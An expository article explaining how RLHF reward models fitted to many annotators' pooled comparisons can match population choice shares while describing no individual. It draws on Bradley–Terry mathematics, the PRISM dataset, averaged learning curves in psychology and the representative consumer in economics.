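# When models fit to pooled human preferences describe no actual individual

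## How reward models are fitted to the choices of many people

A reward model gives each response a score. To fit one, developers of chat assistants have annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, then adjust the model until preferred responses tend to score higher. The developers then train a language model to write responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

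Developers use human choices mostly where there is no right answer to check against. A computer can test whether a sum is correct or whether a program runs, but not which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. That example comes from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on post-training, which is everything done to a language model after it has learned to predict text. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, so comparisons are a fairly easy way to judge quality.

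The choices come from hundreds or thousands of people. The standard procedure fits one model, called a pooled model, to everyone's data without recording which annotator made each choice. At the other extreme, a person-specific model would be fitted to one person's data alone. Developers have practical reasons to prefer a pooled model, in large part because each person supplies so little data.

### From one choice to a trained model

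Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, illustrates a comparison with a prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A, and the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response become one row in the dataset.

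Getting from rows like this to scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A raises it to 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Adding ten points to every reward would not change any prediction, so a single reward means nothing on its own. Lambert stresses that the formula is a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

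The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single score. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise a loss, which for each comparison is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

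When annotators disagree about a pair, their choices push the score gap in opposite directions. Suppose the current gap is 1 in favour of A, which gives A a predicted probability of 0.73. An annotator who picks A adds a loss of 0.31 and pushes the gap up by an amount proportional to 0.27, one minus the predicted probability. An annotator who picks B adds a loss of 1.31 and pushes it down in proportion to 0.73. If many people judge the same pair, the pushes cancel when the predicted probability equals the share of people who picked A. If seven in ten pick A, the gap settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In a real network the balance is only approximate, because all responses share the same parameters and changing one score changes others too.

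Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model whose behaviour they want to change. In the reinforcement-learning version, the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the model it started from. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised.

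Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the score of a response with β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y on prompt x and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO and reward modelling fit the same formula to the same rows of data, so they hardly differ in whose preferences end up in the model.

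### Who labels, and how much

Companies disclose little about their annotators. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000, often with terms that forbid releasing the data, and says much of the first batches is thrown away while the two sides work out what they want. Few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how their developers collected it; the best examples are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. Some interfaces ask annotators for a grade on an eight-point scale without ties, others allow ties, and others record a thumbs up or down. Almost everyone then reduces the answers to chosen and rejected. The developers of Llama 2 included the strength of a preference in the loss, as a margin by which the chosen response's score had to exceed the rejected one's, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements.

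The PRISM dataset documents its participants in unusual detail. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 crowd workers from 75 countries in late 2023, including census-matched samples of 300 in the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and how an AI should behave, then held up to six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that touched their values and two on something controversial.

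Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants never saw. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which offered two responses at each later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a pseudonymous identifier that stays the same across a person's conversations. The ratings can be converted into comparisons, since a response rated 80 beats one rated 60, but the original ratings can't be recovered from those comparisons.

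That is about 46 rated responses per person. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 of the participants, or about 19 pairs each. A reward model with seven billion parameters, the size Raj used, cannot learn someone's tastes from 19 comparisons unless it also relies heavily on other people's comparisons. This is the simplest argument for pooling, and it doesn't depend on whether people are alike.

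Limited overlap between annotators also restricts what anyone can learn from the data. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice at most one person usually labels a given comparison. In PRISM, people brought their own prompts, so any overlap was accidental. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues looked at such clusters and found that differences between people persisted when the subject of the conversation was the same. In PluriHarms, by contrast, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of largely the same prompts.

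Repeated ratings by the same person are even scarcer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same prompt and response twice, and in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* they report 683 such pairs among tens of thousands of ratings. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate an output again. When two people rate different outputs, it is hard to tell whether their ratings differ because of the people or the outputs. Even when they rate the same outputs, repeat ratings are needed to distinguish a lasting difference between them from one person's wavering.

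### Where the annotator drops out

Over a whole dataset, the loss is a sum:

Loss = − Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, cᵢ) − r(xᵢ, dᵢ) ),

where xᵢ is the prompt in comparison i, cᵢ the chosen response and dᵢ the rejected one. The index i counts comparisons. There is no index for people.

In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a pooled model and a personalised model on the same data. Each row contains a prompt, the preferred response, the other response and the user. They trained the pooled model with ordinary DPO, which uses the first three entries and ignores the user. For the personalised model, they learned a short set of vectors for each user and placed it before the prompt, so that the policy's probabilities depend on who is asking. This model's loss is a weighted mix of two terms, one computed with the user's own vectors and the other with a generic set that is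 also used for new users. If only the generic term remains, the loss no longer depends on the user.

The pooled loss doesn't depend on which annotator made each choice, so shuffling the names in the dataset doesn't change the fitted model. If ten people each judge the sky-blue pair once and seven pick A, all ten might have the same 70% chance of picking A, or seven might always pick A and three always pick B. The data are identical in both cases, so the model fits the same gap of 0.85 and predicts a 70% probability of A. That probability is right for every annotator in the first case and for none of them in the second.

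Anyone who fits a pooled model and reads it as a description of people assumes that everybody shares one reward function and that disagreement is random noise around it. Ghafouri and colleagues break this assumption into three parts: each person has a preference about the response, the annotation task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They consider this a reasonable approximation when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. The sky-blue pair surely does, though a request for advice on a divorce might not.

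Xiao and colleagues read the same mathematics as an aggregation rule, in the sense of voting theory, that combines everybody's comparisons into one ranking. This reading doesn't require assuming that people share a reward function or that their disagreement is noise. But the ranking is then like an election result, which isn't a description of any one voter's preferences.

Identity can also be lost before training begins, because anonymous preference data don't record which comparisons came from the same person, and that information can't be restored later. A team that trains a pooled model on PRISM can still use the same data to model individuals later, while a team with anonymous data would have to collect new data. A pooled model can still pick up some individual variation through the prompt, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out in *PRISM-X*, people with different preferences tend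 to ask different things.

### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Developers no longer need much human data for parts of post-training. In *Lecture 7* of the course, Lambert judges that machine-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones for teaching a model to follow instructions. For preference data, one human judgment costs roughly $1 to $10 or more, while a language model's judgment costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that the two perform comparably, and some later studies get the best results by sending hard cases to humans and the rest to a model. Yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human data have high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. Some of this so-called noise must be people disagreeing with one another.

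In one common form of AI feedback, a language model replaces the human annotator. It receives the prompt, two responses and a few principles from a written constitution, and picks the response that fits the principles better. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. Rubric methods depart further from pairwise comparison. A model writes a checklist for each prompt, and a judge scores responses against it. For mathematics and code, automatic checks supply the reward directly.

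Two documents from 2026 show developers using human judgments in different ways. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, and that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. It does not specify how much each contributed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe, has an RLHF stage that uses no new human labels. An existing open reward model provides every score, and the recipe takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. Anyone who follows the recipe inherits whatever judgments went into the reward model, with no way to tell whose they were.

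Human comparisons are also used to rank models. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard built on pairwise votes, reached annual revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses, according to Lambert. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less important as other kinds of supervision spread, but they still consider it central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. If automatic checks keep replacing human comparisons on questions with correct answers, the remaining comparisons will probably be mostly about taste and values, where a single reward function for everyone is least plausible.

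### Does the fitted model match anybody, and does it matter?

Raj fitted a pooled reward model to 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. It identified the preferred response in 64% of their pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The misses could have several causes. Some pairs were near-ties between two short answers from the same model, and some annotators would contradict themselves if asked again. Other misses presumably reflect heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people in the parameters that govern their choices. These causes can't be distinguished from accuracy alone. Raj writes that the pooled fit corresponds to no individual annotator because people use the rating scale differently, but 64% accuracy would be compatible with a population of nearly identical people who choose rather erratically.

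Kirk and colleagues estimate that, in PRISM's American sample, the model people chose most often would win 45% of the time against three random rivals. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but more than half of the choices would still go to other models. A reward model fitted to all these people may not describe any one of them. Whether that would be a defect depends on the use. Someone who ships one assistant to everyone has to settle on one behaviour, and may want only a good compromise from a reward model.

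## What it means for a model to describe a person

Someone who writes that a reward model represents people's preferences could be making any of five claims:

- The parameter claim: some actual person has the same rewards as the model.
- The ranking claim: some actual person would put the responses in the same order as the model does.
- The prediction claim: the model gets a given person's choices mostly right.
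- The share claim: the model gets right what share of people choose each response.
- The welfare claim: the model ranks responses by how well people on the whole would fare with them.

A model that has someone's rewards also ranks responses as that person does, and predicts their choices as well as any Bradley–Terry model could. But a model can rank responses as a person does and still predict their choices poorly. For example, a model with a reward gap of 0.1 in favour of A ranks the pair in the same order as a person whose gap is 3, but it predicts that the person will pick A about 52% of the time, when they actually pick it 95% of the time. The share and welfare claims are about populations, and they can hold even if the model resembles nobody.

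### Two people and a gap of zero

In a population of two, Ana and Ben judge the same pair of responses many times. Ana's reward gap is +2 in favour of A and Ben's is −2, so under the Bradley–Terry model Ana picks A 88% of the time and Ben 12%. Together they pick A in half of all comparisons, so a pooled model has a gap of 0 and predicts 50%.

The share claim holds exactly, but nobody is indifferent between A and B, as a gap of 0 would imply. The model's forecasts for Ana are no better than coin flips, although someone who knew Ana's gap could predict 88% of Ana's choices correctly. The average training loss is 0.69 per comparison, against 0.37 for a pair of models with the right gap for each person. More data of the same kind won't help, since the model's gap would still be 0 after a million comparisons.

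With a single pair, an average can match somebody by luck. If Cleo joins the population and is indifferent, the pooled model describes Cleo. But a reward model scores thousands of responses, and its scores would have to match Cleo's preferences on all of them.

The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* gives the everyday example of a café that takes coffee off the menu and loses customers. If half the customers order coffee every day and the other half order tea, the average order is half coffee and half tea, which no customer prefers. A customer who did have that average taste might have accepted tea. The café's sales figures correctly showed the share of each drink, but they were a poor basis for predicting what each customer would do when the menu changed.

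The welfare claim is harder to check. Adding Ana's gap to Ben's gives 0, so the pooled model matches a planner who adds up rewards. But a gap in the Bradley–Terry model measures how reliably a person picks A, which may differ from how much the choice matters to them. Ana may just dislike bullet points, while Ben may avoid A because it contains advice that would hurt him, and their choices wouldn't reveal that difference.

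Even if rewards did measure welfare, adding them up might not be enough. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a social preference with certain desirable properties must be a weighted average of individual utilities, and most applied welfare analysis rests on this result. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) argue that such analysis can overlook how welfare is distributed. Suppose response A is worth 1 to Ana and −1 to Ben, response B is the reverse, and a third response is worth 0 to both. All three have the same average, but only the third leaves nobody below zero.

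Even when annotators mirror the population, we can't assume that their pooled preferences will serve its welfare. *Does Representation Guarantee Welfare?* (De Raaij, Procaccia and Psomas, 2025) examines when a panel whose make-up reflects the population makes decisions that maximise the population's welfare. It finds that matching the population on combinations of two or more features generally guarantees higher welfare than the usual practice of matching it on each feature separately. This is encouraging for careful sampling, but the link between the panel's make-up and the population's welfare had to be proved.

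### Averaged learning curves

Psychologists encountered a version of Ana and Ben's problem when they plotted learning curves, which show how performance improves with practice. The debate grew in the 1950s, when Murray Sidman (1952) and William Estes (1956) published papers on whether a group's average curve has the same shape as its members' curves.

Suppose sixteen people try to memorise the same list, and each learns it all at once, scoring 20% before that point and 100% from then on. Nobody has learned it on the first trial, but eight people have by the second, four more by the third, two more by the fourth and one more by the fifth. The group averages are 20%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, a smooth curve on which every repetition seems to close half of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Sixteen people who each learned that way would produce the same averages. But nobody in this group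 scored close to 60% on the second trial, when eight people scored 20% and the other eight scored 100%.

*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's warning that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves, so averaged data generally can't reveal their form. The problem is easy to see in rule learning, which the paper studies in people and animals. Each learner either has or hasn't discovered the rule, so the average mostly tracks how many have found it so far.

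Gallistel and colleagues (2004) found that a group's gradual learning curve can hide abrupt, step-like learning in individual animals. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) review this work in *Slow or sudden* and trace the concern back to the 1930s. They add that averaging one animal's trials over a whole session can also hide a jump, so even an individual's curve may not show how that animal learned.

Moore and Kuchibhotla don't conclude that learning is simply sudden. In one set of experiments, mice learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Early in training, they told the tones apart better on occasional trials without water than on ordinary trials. They seem to have learned the rule quickly but taken much longer to follow it consistently when water was available. To average learning curves, Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest lining them up at the point where each animal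 reaches a set standard, rather than at the start of training. With the sixteen list learners, this would recover the step exactly.

*Revisiting Hebb* (Musfeld and Oberauer, 2026) reports a similar result in people, using a task that Donald Hebb introduced in 1961. Participants recall each list straight after seeing it, and one list recurs among new ones. Average recall of the repeated list improves gradually, so for decades psychologists believed that each repetition strengthens the memory a little. Musfeld and Oberauer fitted a model that gives each person their own starting point and rate of learning to two datasets of about 300 people each, one with arrays of coloured squares and one with strings of nine consonants. Learning tended to start late and then go faster than the average curve suggests, and many participants never improved on the repeated material. The corrected curve combines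 the average starting point with the average rate, so it may not match anyone's exactly either, but its shape is probably much closer to a typical learner's.

### Which shapes survive averaging

Averaging can also turn one family of curves into another. Suppose one person keeps half of what they remember from each day to the next and another keeps 90%. Both forget exponentially, losing a constant fraction each day. Their average retention is 70% after one day, 53% after two and 43% after three. As a share of the previous day's average, the drop is 30% on the first day, 24% on the second and 19% on the third, because the fast forgetter soon has little left to lose. This slowing is possible with a power law but not with an exponential curve.

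Psychologists long believed that performance improves with practice according to a power law. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reanalysed 40 datasets covering 475 people and found that an exponential described the individual curve better in more than 80% of cases, while averaging favoured the power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports these figures and finds the same pattern in its own data on the sense of balance. The power law's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the difference was negligible when one curve was fitted to all 921 data points. Exponentials may not be the best description either. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) found that several power laws joined end to end fitted 25,280 individual curves, with 500 measurements each, significantly better than a single power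 law did. Performance often dipped briefly at the joins before improving again, and averaging over thousands of people would hide these dips.

Averaging across people does preserve straight lines. Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, give the example of memory scanning, where the time someone needs to find an item in short-term memory rises linearly with the number of items held there. If one person takes 400 milliseconds plus 30 per item and another takes 500 plus 50 per item, the average is 450 plus 40 per item, a straight line whose intercept and slope are the averages of theirs. Some logarithmic and power laws also keep their form if researchers first take logarithms to make them linear. Exponential curves and the S-shaped Gompertz curves used to describe growth do not. Even with straight lines, though, averaging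 preserves only the general form, and neither person in the example takes 450 milliseconds plus 40 per item.

Erdfelder and colleagues focused mainly on models that explain responses by hidden mental steps. In a simple model of recognition memory, a person recognises an old word with probability D and otherwise guesses "old" with probability g, so they get it right with probability D + (1 − D)g. Suppose D and g are both 0.8 for one person and both 0.2 for another. They get 96% and 36% right, or 66% on average, but putting the average value of 0.5 for both D and g into the formula gives 75%. The mismatch arises because the person with the better memory is also more likely to guess "old", and it would disappear if D and g were uncorrelated across people. In simulations, Erdfelder and colleagues found that aggregate data give trustworthy estimates of the group's mean parameters under fairly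 general conditions, as long as a few preconditions hold.

With more than two responses, even the share claim may hold only approximately for a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one person scores A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, while a second person is indifferent among all three. Averaged over the two people, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matches those figures has to predict that A beats C 83% of the time, because its score gaps add up, but the true average is 74%.

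A model's good fit to pooled data is weak evidence that it describes individuals. In *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* (1994), Ashby, Maddox and Lee examined two standard models of how people judge similarity and identify stimuli. Both often fit averaged data excellently even when they fail to fit any individual's data. Averaging changes the structure of the data, in these cases in a way that improves the models' fit.

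### The representative consumer

Many macroeconomic models are also pooled, treating the choices of all consumers as those of a single "representative" consumer who maximises utility. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) raised four objections to this approach, three about the theory and one about testing it.

Kirman's starting point is that there's no formal reason why a group of people who each maximise their own utility should collectively behave like one person maximising utility. Mathematical results from the 1970s show that total demand keeps very few of the regularities of individual demand. A society can choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, which a textbook consumer would never do. These problems remain even when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. Greater differences between people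 sometimes remove them, because individual jumps in demand then happen at different prices and smooth each other out. In one limiting case, total demand behaves exactly like that of a single textbook consumer, but Kirman adds that this consumer still doesn't represent the individuals in any meaningful way.

A representative consumer who reproduces total demand today may stop doing so after a change in policy, because the change affects people differently. Kirman cites a study of stricter margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy stock. The new rules affected only some investors, so the single investor who had matched the market before no longer did. As with the café, this is a problem for the share claim under new conditions.

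Kirman objects that any test of such a model is a test of two hypotheses at once, the theory of behaviour and the assumption that one consumer can represent everybody. For instance, American consumption is smoother than economists expected from a single consumer who plans spending around long-run income, and some of them took this as evidence against the theory. But a model whose consumers all follow the theory and differ only in age also produces the smooth pattern.

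Even a representative consumer whose choices always match the population's total demand can be a misleading guide to welfare, because it can prefer situation A to situation B when every real consumer prefers B to A. Michael Jerison first gave a numerical example in a 1984 working paper, later published as Jerison (2023), *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*. Kirman's article illustrates the reversal with a drawing, but the consumer in the drawing matches total demand only in the two situations compared. Jerison requires a match at every combination of prices and total income, so a poor fit cannot explain the reversal.

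Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, shows how large the disagreement can get. There are two goods and two consumers with equal incomes. When the price of the first good doubles, each consumer needs 75% more income to be as well off as before. We can work out what the representative consumer needs by raising the price in tiny steps. At each step, the extra income that keeps a consumer as well off is the price rise times the amount of the good the consumer is buying. For the representative consumer, that amount is the average of what the two real consumers buy.

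The two real consumers both need 75% more income by the time the price has doubled, but they need slightly different amounts as it rises, because one can switch between the goods more easily than the other. The representative consumer's compensation starts out between the two, so one real consumer is a little short. Jerison built the example so that consumers who fall below their original standard of living buy far less of the first good. Average purchases therefore drop, the compensation for the next step is smaller, and soon both real consumers are short. Over the whole price increase, the representative consumer needs only 12% more income.

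Now suppose the price doubles and everyone gets 40% more income. The representative consumer needed only 12% to make up for the higher price, so it is better off. Both real consumers needed 75% and are worse off, even though together they buy exactly what the representative consumer would buy at any prices.

The 1997 example relies on peculiar tastes, since both consumers buy less of the second good as they get richer. Jerison also gives conditions that rule out the reversal. It can't happen if, at all prices, the distribution of income is the best one according to some social welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by everyone's utility. With only two goods and two consumers, it also can't happen if a certain covariance matrix is never zero. This matrix contains the covariances, across consumers, between how each would spend extra income and how much compensation each would need for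 a price rise.

Other conditions allow a reversal but keep it small. One is that the representative consumer divides its budget between goods in the same proportions however rich it is, as in most macroeconomic models. Another is that each person's share of total income is fixed and people buy more of every good as they get richer. In one common model that meets the first condition, the compensation for a doubled price can't be off by more than about 6%. Jerison's examples based on a standard model of economic growth are off by less than 3.4%. In the 1984 example, a payment of under 0.5% of total income would have removed the disagreement.

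If the representative consumer chose A when it could have afforded what it would buy in B, at least one real consumer must prefer A. The reversals come from preferences that economists infer from many choices, never from a direct choice of this kind. Reward models learn from direct comparisons, so Jerison's proof doesn't apply to them as it stands. Whether they can also contradict a unanimous preference needs a separate argument.

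When a representative consumer never disagrees with everyone at once, its preferences match some social welfare function, but it may not be one that anybody would choose. Jerison points out that these preferences give more weight to richer people, because they consume more. A pooled reward model likewise gives more weight to annotators who supply more comparisons, which nobody would defend as a principle of fairness.

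### When a model that resembles nobody is good enough

The usual defence of a model that describes no actual person is that it doesn't have to resemble anyone to be useful. This defence is stronger when nobody needs the model to explain how individuals behave. The Psychonomic Society article accepts that an average is often fine when the question is about the average, such as whether a training programme improves reading overall. Kirman rejects a version of the defence in which the representative consumer is a convenient fiction that tracks the basic path of the economy, while real people's trading only produces movements around that path, because nothing guarantees that an economy knocked off the path will return to it.

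*Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026) reports that pupils' average accuracy on a given pitch rose from 66% on the first practice to 73% on the thirtieth. The paper presents this curve as a summary of the population, not a law that each learner follows. It also notes that fewer pupils remained at the higher practice counts, so some of the late improvement may only reflect which pupils kept practising.

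For reward models, the reply supports the share claim. A developer who wants to know which of two responses more users will pick doesn't need to know what any one user is like. In Ana and Ben's case, the pooled model predicts this perfectly as long as the users and the available choices stay the same.

The prediction claim also has some support. Psychologists have found in simulations that pooled estimates can outperform separate ones when people differ only slightly and each provides little data, as Erdfelder and colleagues note. In *Risks of Drawing Inferences about Cognitive Processes from Model Fits*, Estes and Maddox (2005) likewise treat the choice between individual and average fits as a trade-off between risks. PRISM has so few comparisons per person that a pooled model may well predict a participant's next choice better than a person-specific model would, even if the participant's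 rewards are quite different from the pooled ones.

Anyone who makes this reply has already conceded the parameter and ranking claims, so the reply does not support them. The welfare claim is the one that matters most to a developer who has to pick one behaviour for everybody, and it needs a separate argument. If seven in ten users slightly prefer a breezy answer about a medical diagnosis and the other three find it upsetting, a pooled model can predict the vote exactly and still rank the more harmful answer first.

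## What a single reward function learns from people who disagree

Even if every annotator chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, their pooled choices usually don't follow that model when their rewards differ. A developer who fits a single Bradley–Terry model anyway gets the closest approximation it allows to the pooled choices.

### Why a group doesn't choose like one of its members

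In a Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between responses A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Averaging people's choices can break this rule, as the earlier example of two people and three responses showed. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even when each person's choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, the group's average choices may not fit any single one.

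The mismatch can be more drastic than in that example. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The pooled fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% preference in every pair, when the true figure is 67%. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

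### Scores follow the average win rate

Let p(a, c) be the share of people's choices between a and c that go to a. Assume unlimited data, with every pair of responses compared equally often, and a model free to give each response any score. Raising r(a) a little changes the loss at a rate proportional to

Σ_c [ σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c) ],

where the sum runs over all the other responses c. At the best fit this has to be zero, because otherwise moving r(a) would reduce the loss further. Dividing by the number of other responses gives

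average of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = average of p(a, c).

The left side is the predicted rate at which a beats a randomly drawn alternative, and the right side is the actual rate. The fitted model therefore matches every response's overall win rate, even though it can mispredict individual pairs, as it does with the cycle.

If r(a) > r(b), then under the model response a is more likely than response b to beat any given opponent, so a has the higher predicted win rate. (Each response counts as winning half its comparisons with itself, so that a and b have the same opponents.) Since predicted and actual win rates are equal, the scores rank responses by their actual win rates.

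Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to the pooled preferences of people who disagree ranks responses by win rate. This is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO produces the same order.

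Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied HH-RLHF, a real dataset with a known disagreement. Annotators picked the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers fitted one reward model to each half and one to both, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. On ordinary questions of helpfulness, the helpfulness model matched annotators' choices 73% of the time, the harmlessness model 50%, and the combined model 68%.

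The combined model matches neither set of judgments. Many kinds of compromise could produce figures like these, so they don't test the Borda result. In a separate experiment that did test it, using artificial data, the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

### A perfect fit that describes nobody

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of people who judge short, medium and long summaries. Type A loves long summaries, type B loves short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones. The table also lists the choices that follow from their rewards.

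| | Reward: short | Reward: medium | Reward: long | Medium over short | Medium over long | Short over long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.7% | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 50% |
| Average of the types | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Pooled model | 0 | 0.013 | 0 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50% |

Short and long beat each other equally often, so their pooled scores are equal, and we can set both to 0. Medium beats each of them 50.32% of the time, so its score is ln(0.5032/0.4968), or about 0.013. Unlike in the earlier examples, these scores reproduce all three pooled percentages exactly. A developer who tested the model on a million new choices from the same population would find no error in its predicted shares.

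Nobody in the population has the pooled model's reward gap of 0.013. Type A's gaps between medium and the other two lengths are 1 and −3, type B's are −3 and 1, and type C's are both 1. The model ranks medium first and the other two lengths equal, which matches only type C, a third of the population. Even for type C, it predicts that people choose medium 50.3% of the time, when they actually do so 73% of the time. The pooled model's average loss is 0.69 per comparison, while three separate models, each with the right rewards for one type, would average 0.40.

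A perfect fit to pooled data is therefore no evidence that the model matches anyone. If everyone were almost indifferent, preferring medium by 0.013, the pooled choices would be the same.

The tiny gap can still have a large effect on the assistant. When training has found the best policy, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the three lengths start out equally likely, the policy writes medium summaries 33.6% of the time when β is 1, 64% of the time when β is 0.01, and almost always when β is 0.001.

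Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", because the average reward is higher for short and long summaries than for medium ones. But medium summaries may be an acceptable choice for an assistant that has to treat everyone the same. They give every type a reward of 1, while always writing long summaries gives type A a reward of 4 and the other two types 0. Someone who cares about the worst-off users could prefer the pooled model's answer, although that isn't why the fitting procedure produced it.

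### Disagreement shrinks the gaps

When people's reward gaps vary, the pooled gap is usually closer to zero than the average gap. Suppose one person has a gap of 4 in favour of A and another has a gap of 0. They pick A 98% and 50% of the time, or 74% on average, which corresponds to a pooled gap of 1.05, while their average gap is 2. The pooled gap is smaller because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as gaps grow. Going from a gap of 2 to a gap of 4 adds only 10 percentage points to the probability of choosing A, while going from 2 to 0 subtracts 38.

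Statisticians call this attenuation, and they know it well from logistic regression, which uses the same curve. A subject-specific coefficient describes how much some change shifts one person's log-odds, and a population-averaged coefficient describes how much it shifts the log-odds of the overall share. Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988), in *Models for Longitudinal Data*, gave an approximation that connects the two. For reward gaps that follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance V, it becomes

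pooled gap ≈ m / √(1 + 0.35V).

With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the variance V is 4 and the pooled gap is about 1.3. (Averaging the probabilities directly gives 1.24.) The pooled model predicts that people pick A a little under 80% of the time, while a person with the average gap picks it 88% of the time. About 16% of this population prefer B.

Gaps shrink more on contested pairs than on pairs people agree about, so a developer can't undo the effect by lowering β, which scales every gap by the same factor. The pooled model therefore gives relatively more weight to the qualities everybody likes, which might be an advantage for a general-purpose assistant.

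Shrinkage doesn't change which of two responses the population's choices favour if people's gaps are spread symmetrically around the average. When the spread is lopsided, the pooled gap can have the opposite sign from the average gap. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people have a gap of 1 in favour of an option and the rest have a large gap against it. If the large gap is 10, the average is −2.3. But the population picks the option 51% of the time, so the pooled model gives it a score advantage of about 0.05. Making the minority's dislike a hundred times stronger would leave the pooled model practically unchanged, since they already reject the option almost every time.

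For linear reward models and normally distributed comparisons, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's parameters, with more weight on people whose choices are less predictable. On a single comparison, the weight is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of picking A, so it is 0.25 for someone who picks A half the time and 0.02 for someone who picks it 98% of the time. Someone with very strong preferences still has one vote per comparison, but no more, so the paper goes too far in concluding that in the limit the fit ignores the people who care most. In its example, the population would pick the option 73% of the time without the minority and 51% of the time with it.

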